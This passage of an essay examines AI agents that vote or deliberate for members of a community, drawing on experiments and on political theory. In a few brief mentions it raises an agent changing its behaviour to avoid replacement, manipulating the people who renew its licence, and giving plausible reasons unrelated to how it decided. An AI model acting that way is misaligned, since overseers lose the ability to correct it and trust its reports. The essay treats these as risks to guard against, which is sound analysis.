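The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. The Cooperative AI Foundation suspects that people don't check their agents because the discussions have no real-world effect. That seems likely, and an association deciding on a £3,000 bill would probably get more corrections, though it would also have more members who never answer their email.

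Users made only a few corrections, often to soften a view they thought the agent had stated too strongly. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another replaced "always" with "generally" and added an exception for national security. The instructions against hedging may well have caused some of these errors. Other users wanted the agent to mention a second consideration, and one complained about a passage of expert prose, "I don't even know what this is saying."

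Sometimes the agent's rewrite missed the point of a user's objection. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent acknowledged this in the new version but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

A correction usually changes the agent's memory and so its future opinions, but it leaves past opinions on similar questions unchanged. If an agent has made the same mistake in fifty discussions, its user may have up to fifty opinions to fix by hand. The site also can't tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed her mind. It could ask her, because only a correction shows that the interview went wrong.

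### A set of statements instead of a consensus

If a single statement for everyone tends to be bland, a community could ask for several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to turn many people's opinions into a short list of statements that represents the range of views. The method uses a language model to write new statements and predict how well each one captures a given person's view.

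Fish and colleagues test whether a list of k statements is fair to n people by matching each person to one statement, so that every statement has an equal share of the people, n/k. The list fails if some group of at least n/k people all rate their assigned statements below some level θ, when they could all have had the same statement and rated it θ or higher. A list that passes satisfies what they call *balanced justified representation*.

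The procedure builds the list one statement at a time. The model writes a statement that n/k of the remaining people can all rate as highly as possible. The procedure then assigns those people to that statement and repeats with everyone else.

It is easy to see why the result passes the test. Take any group of n/k or more people who could all have had a statement they rate at θ or higher, and look at the first member whom the procedure matched. The rest of the group was still unmatched at that point, so the procedure could have chosen the group's statement. It must have chosen one that did at least as well, which means that this member rates her own statement at θ or higher, and the group has no complaint. (The argument assumes that the model writes and predicts perfectly, so its answers need separate checking.)

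If the association asked for twenty statements, each would represent five of the 100 owner households. Nine would be for the fee cut, seven for insulation and four for the repair fund. Each statement should represent the same number of households because, as *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) points out, a list with one statement for a popular view and one for a rare view misrepresents opinion by giving both the same space.

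Fish and colleagues tried the method on American opinions about abortion. They drew five statements from the views of 100 people and showed them to another 100. When each person in the second group was matched to one statement, 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is impressive on such a divisive subject, and it is hard to imagine a single consensus statement satisfying 84 people out of 100 as well.

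But the association has only one building, and a list of views doesn't settle whether to insulate it. The list is most useful before a vote, when a community agent could draft a serious plan for each statement so that members have real alternatives to choose from.

### Influence through an agent's instructions

When agents argue as well as vote, their style matters. In the simulated budget discussions described earlier, wordier and less cooperative agents had more influence. Anthis and colleagues also ran 6,000 discussions in which every agent used one of Google's Gemini models, and the table shows roughly how large the effects were. A gain of one point means that another 1% of the final budget went where the represented person wanted it.

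| Change | Gain for the represented person, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| The least cooperative setting instead of the most | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

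The figures for length and cooperativeness are calculated as if each extra word or step had the same effect. If the two effects also add up, an agent that is both long-winded and stubborn gains about 6.5 points over one that is brief and agreeable, which is as much as a person gains from being represented at all. In the original experiment, which mixed models from five companies, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least. If members of a community chose their own models, those who could pay for a better one might get more say.

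Some of this is fair. An owner with damp bedrooms has good reason to want a pushier agent than a neighbour who hardly cares. But members lose nothing by asking for one, so once people know that it works, everybody has a reason to do it, and the group can no longer tell from pushiness who cares most. The agents' discussions would just be longer and ruder. In a survey, 80% of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

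A community could give every agent the same model and word limit and rotate the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues also suggest a speaking budget, which would let an agent save its turns for the questions its member cares about. Speaking up would again involve a tradeoff, since each turn used would leave fewer for other questions.

### What people preferred

The 746 people in the other experiment by Anthis and colleagues also compared the designs. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI safety topic, and rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10.

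| Process | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Personal agent | An agent interviewed the person, then took part in the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People liked speaking for themselves most, having their own agent second, and giving their views to a single AI least. They rated direct discussion and personal agents about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI.

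According to Anthis and colleagues, personal agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when a single AI replaced direct discussion, and 82% of the loss in fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire after each process. Agents recovered only a little over half of the gap on the direct ratings in the table, and about 40% on ratings that people gave during the discussions. The ranking of the three processes, with direct discussion first, personal agents second and a single AI last, is more trustworthy than any of these percentages.

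Even in the direct discussion, participants talked only to AI agents with invented backgrounds, and some found it hard to keep up with them. The 7.6 therefore doesn't show how people would rate a meeting with their neighbours. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion. They also had no money at stake and lost nothing to a real person.

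Participants liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, if their agents were set to be less cooperative. A company that sells personal agents therefore has an incentive to make the agents stubborn to satisfy customers, even though a group of stubborn agents may serve the people they represent worse than a group of reasonable ones.

### Weighing the designs

A single community agent avoids this arms race because households don't have separate agents competing for influence, and it can read every interview with the same care. It can also look for a plan that nobody thought to ask for. But it may decide close calls by its own leanings. The owners could test for this by running it several times with the interviews in a different order. If the plan changes, something other than what the owners said is affecting it. They could also change the interviews of five owners who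 want lower fees so that they favour insulation, and check whether the plan changes in a sensible way.

Personal agents whose votes go through a published rule are much easier to check. Every owner can look at her own agent's ballot, and anyone can recount the votes. This protects against a hidden trade-off between members, but not against a mistake that the agents share. The repair fund beats insulation by 65 to 35, so a shared leaning towards insulation could reverse the result by changing only 16 votes, and the count would still look like the independent judgment of 100 households. The association could catch this by asking a random sample of owners to vote for themselves and comparing their votes with their agents'.

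Giving each member an agent also gives people a reason to create extra ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation admits that somebody could send several agents into a Habermolt discussion to sway the result. Personal agents therefore need the same identity checks as quadratic voting.

A mediator leaves the final decision to people, who can reject a bad draft, so its mistakes are the least dangerous, at least for those who take part. However, groups using the Habermas Machine needed about 15 minutes per question, which is fine for an insulation plan but too long for most DAO votes.

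For an important choice, the association could combine the designs. A community agent would draft several distinct plans from a representative list of statements, and a mediator would help owners who want to amend them. Each owner would then rank the plans, and a personal agent would vote only for those who had asked it to. The association would publish the count, including how many ballots came from people and from agents. If the agents' ballots changed the winner, the owners could check those ballots with the households concerned before anyone ordered the scaffolding.

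## What gives an AI agent the authority to decide for others

The authority to act for someone usually comes from her permission or a rule that binds her. Knowing what she wants or what is good for her is not enough. An owner's sister may know exactly how the owner will vote on the insulation plan, and the owner's doctor may know better than she does what damp bedrooms do to her lungs, but neither can vote for her. Even if an agent predicted all 100 owners' votes perfectly, the association would still have to decide whether to treat the agent's output as a decision.

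The same gap exists for groups. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that scapegoating an innocent person might serve a society's collective interest by averting violence, yet could still be wrong. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, shows how easily a theory of interests can leave out the people who have them. She reads Burke as treating interests as objective and "unattached", existing regardless of what any particular person wants. If representation meant only serving such interests, someone could represent Bristol's trade without being chosen by any merchant there.

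### Authorisation and accountability

*Authorisation* is how a representative gets the position, such as by election or appointment. *Accountability*, in Pitkin's sense, is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, typically by voting the representative out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that neither sets a standard for how well the representative performs. A properly elected member can therefore be useless, and doing the job brilliantly doesn't give someone a right to the seat.

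With an AI agent, it can be hard to say what the members have authorised. A human delegate is still the same person after the election, but a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, and anyone with access can edit its instructions. If the members approve an agent in March and the supplier changes the model in June, their approval may not cover what the agent does in July. The approval should therefore name the model, the instructions, the kinds of decision and an end date. After any change, the association could rerun last year's decisions and hold a new vote if several came out differently.

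A personal agent needs permission only from the member it represents. A community agent also binds people who voted against appointing it. The owners' approval gives it weaker authority over the renters, who had no vote.

Accountability is harder to achieve, because although members can switch an agent off, that threat is unlikely to improve its conduct the way an approaching election may improve a politician's. It would be more alarming if the agent did change its behaviour to avoid being replaced.

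According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge thinks people rely too heavily on punishment even with human representatives. In her alternative, the *selection model*, they focus on choosing someone who already shares their goals. Accountability then mostly means that the representative explains what they did and why, and ideally both sides ask questions to find out whether they still agree.

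This suits software quite well. The association can test an agent on hundreds of past decisions before appointing it, which no human candidate would accept. The agent's explanations are the weak part, because a language model can write a plausible reason for its vote that had little to do with how it decided. Members can check some reasons by experiment. If the agent says it opposes a roof garden because of the cost, they can show it the same plan at half the price and see whether its vote changes.

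Owners can still punish the people behind the agent. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane listed seven ways to restrain international bodies that nobody elects, and several would work on a firm that runs an agent. The owners could withhold the firm's fee, take it to court, move to a competitor or damage its reputation. But the firm may blame the software supplier, and the supplier may blame instructions that a committee wrote two years earlier. The association should name one person or firm as responsible before the agent decides anything.

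Pitkin recommended judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against their constituents' preferences. An agent could be given a trustee's powers on the condition that it publishes its reason whenever it departs from what members said, and that the responsible person is willing to defend that reason.

### Deferring to judgments one does not share

Suppose the agent is better informed than the members. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to political arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to others, even those who know more. Lafont (2020) later explained in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the other's decisions to match those they would make themselves if they thought about the matter with the relevant information. For example, a voter who picks a candidate by tossing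 a coin defers blindly.

An owner who never reads her agent's reasons can still defer to it without doing so blindly, if she has good evidence that it votes as she would. Someone who knows nothing about boilers can defer to a neighbour who shares her aims in the same way. But an owner who trusts an agent only because it tends to be right is deferring blindly, even if she consents, since the right decision may conflict with everything she cares about. Lafont compares such consent to authorising a dictator, because people who do so don't live in a democracy even if they can later change their minds.

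Lafont argues that people can't make a decision their own, even one that is probably correct, without knowing the reasons for it. A majority might permit gene editing of embryos because the technique is harmless, or because the lives it saves outweigh the risks. Someone who accepts the decision without knowing which reason it rests on can't tell which of her other beliefs to revise. An owner who learns from a reliable agent only that insulation is the right choice doesn't know whether the reason is lower bills or the renters' health, and those reasons support different choices when the association next considers a lift.

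The usual reply is that people already defer to others. Patients take medicines they can't explain, and voters elect representatives whose bills they never read. *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a commentary on Lafont's book, raises the division of labour as a challenge to her view, since citizens often know little about politics and seem to decide on weak grounds. A DAO with thousands of votes a year could hardly function if every member had to form a view on each.

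But Lafont doesn't object to delegation, or to voters relying on like-minded representatives, so this reply doesn't answer her main objection. It does raise a more useful question, which is what reason a member has to expect the agent to agree with her. The Stanford students had a weak reason, since their agents matched 62% of their votes. An owner who wants lower fees has no reason to expect agreement from an agent that votes for whatever its model rates best for the building. An agent that accurately followed a member's own reflective preferences would satisfy Lafont's test, but the experiments with AI trustees can't show that any agent does this, because nobody in them reflected on their preferences.

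Lafont seems to go too far in applying the objection to small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question and recommend an answer. She says that people outside the group have no more reason to think its majority shares their values than to think its minority does. But if 60% of a large random sample favours a plan, someone with no idea where she stands should think there is about a 60% chance that she would agree with the majority. Lafont's objection is stronger for people who do know something about themselves. An owner who can barely pay the current fee has good reason to doubt that a majority of better-off owners speaks for her.

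She also worries that deference exaggerates support. If passive citizens adopt a recommendation they haven't examined, its support might rise from 65% to 80%, making opponents look far more isolated than they are. Thousands of agents following one recommendation would have the same effect.

Lafont thinks that a majority that forces a policy on others owes them an answer to the concerns they actually have, even if those concerns seem mistaken. By this standard, someone has to explain to the fee-cutters what will happen to a household that can't afford £3,000, and telling them that a model has weighed every interview isn't enough.

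### Norms for the role

The accounts so far tie an agent's authority to what members want or would want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that an AI system should instead follow the norms appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

They point out that much current training already works this way, whatever developers call it. When a company pays people to compare two answers from a language model, it usually asks which is more helpful or less harmful. The raters are applying a standard for good answers rather than reporting what they would enjoy, so their choices are evidence about that standard.

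The paper sketches the norms for an assistant that serves one person. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what she wants or that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm other people for her.

These norms fit a personal agent reasonably well. A community agent is more like a clerk or a returning officer, whom people expect to be neutral, keep accurate records and treat identical requests the same way. The two roles conflict because an advocate's job is to press her client's case, which a clerk must not do. An operator who gives one system both jobs leaves the model to choose between them.

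Negotiated norms are practical because members can discuss ten rules more easily than the details of a trained model, and an agent can follow rules without estimating how much each plan would benefit each household. Norms can also protect a minority from the majority. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that writes stories copied from published authors, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

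Gabriel asks how to choose the principles when people reasonably disagree about morality. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else of it, so building it into AI would impose it on them. He looks instead for principles that come from a fair process, and considers three:

- People with different outlooks may already agree on some principles for their own reasons, as many do on human rights.
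- They may ask what they would choose behind John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society.
- They may discuss and vote on the principles, which shows that people have actually endorsed them and so can give the principles legitimacy.

Each process has a weakness. People who agree on the word "fairness" may mean different things by it. Agreement behind a veil of ignorance is hypothetical, so an owner could fairly object that they never agreed to anything. Gabriel concedes that voting on principles brings back the paradoxes of social choice and the question of who votes. He and Geoff Keeling argue in *A matter of principle?* (2025) that instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless give AI systems too little guidance on their own. According to the research group MINT's summary, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster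 and Daniel Kilov argue in a 2025 article that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions each fail to give an AI's answers to morally contested questions enough justification or political legitimacy.

### The reply from preferences

Defenders of preferences have a theorem on their side, which John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each member i has consistent preferences, even between gambles, so that a function Uᵢ can represent them. Suppose that the agent's choices are equally consistent, that everyone shares the same beliefs about what will happen, and that the agent prefers one option to another whenever all the members do. Then the agent must rank options by

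U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are fixed. If an agent's norms lead it to rank options in a way that no such sum could, it is either inconsistent or willing to go against a preference that every member shares. That is an uncomfortable position for something that claims to represent them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the starting assumptions. Many people have no settled view on how much independence they would give up for a warmer home, and a function that ranks every option would attribute one to them anyway. The shared-beliefs condition also fails in the association, because owners disagree about whether insulation pays for itself. And the theorem doesn't specify the weights, which can determine the result.

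Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He thought that someone who didn't know which member she would turn out to be should treat each possibility as equally likely and so want the highest average benefit. Gabriel suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance might instead want to protect the worst-off. In the association's ratings, insulation has the highest average benefit, but the repair fund is better for the worst-off. The veil keeps the choosers from favouring themselves, but they could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

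A simpler reply is that norms themselves depend on what people care about. People bargain over a rule because it affects them, and when two rules conflict, somebody has to ask which matters more to the people concerned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept this, since they treat preferences as information about what people value. Where people can't agree on norms, they suggest using the ones people would hypothetically agree on, but such agreement is no easier to check than idealised preferences. They also suggest letting each party run its own system when the effects on others are small, but 100 households can't each insulate the building their own way.

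Norms are much better for ruling out options than for choosing among them. A rule that no household may lose its heating, or face a bill it can't afford, would exclude some versions of each plan. But the fee cut, the repair fund and insulation could all still meet the rule, and the association would have to ask its members which one they want.

### The power of whoever writes the instructions

Preferences and norms both reach an agent as text that somebody wrote. Andrew Hall, the political scientist who wrote *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, found that small changes to a model's instructions affected how often it agreed with the proxy adviser ISS. Hall concludes that JPMorgan may escape the ideology of outside advisers, but that some of it "simply moves into the prompting phase". Rewriting the proposals could also change the model's votes, so the operator isn't the only one who can influence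 them.

An AI agent's authority matters more when many people use the same system. Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation may move a shareholder vote by 20 percentage points, and notes that ISS and Glass Lewis together have over 90% of the market for voting advice. If three AI systems replaced them, the few people who write the systems' instructions could have similar influence over thousands of companies. Hall would like AI companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks instead of one supposedly neutral model.

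A committee member in the association might write "protect the long-term value of the building" or "keep costs affordable for every household". Few owners would object to either, but the first favours insulation and the second favours the fee cut.

Publishing the instructions helps because owners can see which sentence the committee chose. It helps less if the committee publishes both sentences, since the result then depends on which one the model prioritizes. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds similar discretion in the training of language models. The people who compare answers have to interpret abstract principles and settle conflicts between them, much as judges do, and the paper warns that a list of principles can create a false sense of ethical compliance. The association should therefore also publish worked cases, such as what the agent would do about a £5,000 repair that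 one household can't afford. It could also adopt Hall's suggestion of warning people whenever a small change of wording reverses a recommendation.

Published instructions suit almost any community agent. They matter most when the agent makes many similar decisions, because members can compare the cases. They help little with an unusual decision that nobody wrote a rule for.

### Letting members overrule the agent

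*Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026) describes a voting platform on which a member's direct vote always overrides her delegate's. The delegate votes on her behalf only when she doesn't take part. If she later votes, her vote counts and the delegation ends for that issue without her having to cancel it. She can also limit the delegation to one topic or one decision, and withdraw it at any time before voting closes.

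Macrini designed the rule for human delegates, but it suits personal agents very well. Suppose the agents share a bias towards insulation and wrongly vote for it on behalf of 16 of the 65 households that prefer the repair fund, so that insulation wins 51 to 49. If two of those 16 households notice and cast their own votes, the repair fund wins 51 to 49. But only 8 of 91 Habermolt users ever revised an opinion. At that rate, one or two of the 16 would step in, and one would only produce a tie.

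Votiverse also lets delegated votes travel along a chain. If Alex delegates to his neighbour Beth, and Beth delegates to Carlos, Carlos casts all three votes unless Beth votes directly, in which case she casts her own and Alex's. If Carlos is Beth's AI agent, a program Alex has never seen could cast his vote, even though he chose to trust Beth. Members should be able to specify that only people may cast their votes.

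The override works best for decisions that stay open for a week or more and matter enough for people to check them. It can't help with a burst pipe at midnight, and it doesn't apply to a community agent, which doesn't cast separate votes for its members. The nearest equivalent for a community agent would be a right of appeal, under which a decision goes to a full vote if, say, ten households object within a fortnight. Macrini leaves open whether easy delegation will make people stop reading about the issues. If it did, the override would be weaker because fewer people would be able to use it.

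An agent can also ask the member it represents before it votes. Nobody will answer a thousand questions a year, so the agent has to choose which decisions to ask about. If p is the probability that its guess about her view is right and s is what a mistake would cost her in pounds, it could ask first about the decisions with the highest (1 − p)s. A treasury vote with £500 at stake for her scores 100 if the agent is 80% sure of her view, while a vote on a new logo with £2 at stake scores 1 if the agent is only 50% sure.

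Letting an agent vote when it is confident and ask the member when it is unsure works only if its confidence is accurate. Among the votes on which it is 80% sure, it should be right about 80% of the time, and the only way to check is to ask members about some votes where it is already confident. Asking is most useful for rare decisions that involve a personal trade-off, such as taking on a loan, and doesn't help with members who never reply.

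### Mandates that run out

Dismissing an agent takes organisation, and people who are too busy to vote are usually too busy to organise. An agent with an expiring mandate stops by default and continues only if the members renew the mandate.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses hardware to make an agent's authority depend on support from the people it affects. In each period, those people can contribute to letting the agent run or to halting it. If support is high enough, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing, and it stops when the licence expires or the computing runs out. A separate safety limit caps the amount of computing, and no level of support can raise that limit.

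The scheme measures each side's support by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces 36. The agent runs, although the opponent gave more than all the supporters together. The formula rewards broad support but, like quadratic voting, it also rewards fake identities. If the opponent split the 36 units equally among nine accounts, they would count as (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that somebody else has checked that each contributor is a different person.

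Their scheme also requires more net support to start an agent than to keep it running. This stops the agent from switching on and off with every small change of opinion, though it gives an agent already in office an advantage over a new one.

They think a temporary licence suits agents with a definable community, verifiable outcomes, and effects that are serious but mostly reversible, such as those managing a DAO's treasury or allocating a city's resources. It is a poor fit for personal assistants, which answer to one person, and for anything that could do irreversible harm. The association might therefore let its agent approve repairs of up to £500 for a year at a time, but only make recommendations about insulation, which would remain in place after the licence expired.

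The main unsolved problem, by their own account, is that the agent may manipulate the people who decide whether it continues. It could do this without deliberate scheming. If the association's agent writes the monthly newsletter, it will probably describe its own year flatteringly. Someone else should write whatever the owners read before they vote on renewal.

### Levels of democratic control

These safeguards don't determine who sets the agent's instructions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how far an authority has handed such decisions to a democratic process. In the examples below, the authority is the association's committee and the process is an assembly of randomly chosen residents.

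| Level | Role of the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The committee writes the agent's instructions |
| 1 | Informs the authority | The assembly makes suggestions, and the committee uses what it likes |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision, which the authority can amend or veto on terms set in advance | The assembly writes the instructions, and the committee can reject them only on published grounds |
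| 3 | Makes binding decisions | The committee must adopt the assembly's instructions if they are feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs | A new assembly meets whenever the supplier changes the model |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen | Residents' bodies that check one another decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A high level doesn't guarantee a democratic result. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at level 4, but it wasn't designed to be representative of Meta's users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its level. They ask, for instance, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders can hold it to its promises. Moving up a level with a weak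 process can be dangerous because it may bind everyone to a bad decision.

They don't prescribe a level for every decision, but they think the case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. The colour of the stairwell doesn't meet the last condition, so the committee can leave it to the agent. Instructions on major building work meet all three, since the renters will live with the results and can't easily move. A binding assembly would suit these decisions, as long as it includes renters and has time to hear from a surveyor. If the only people willing to attend are a dozen owners who already want the fee cut, the association would do better to stay at level 1 until it can recruit a fairer sample.
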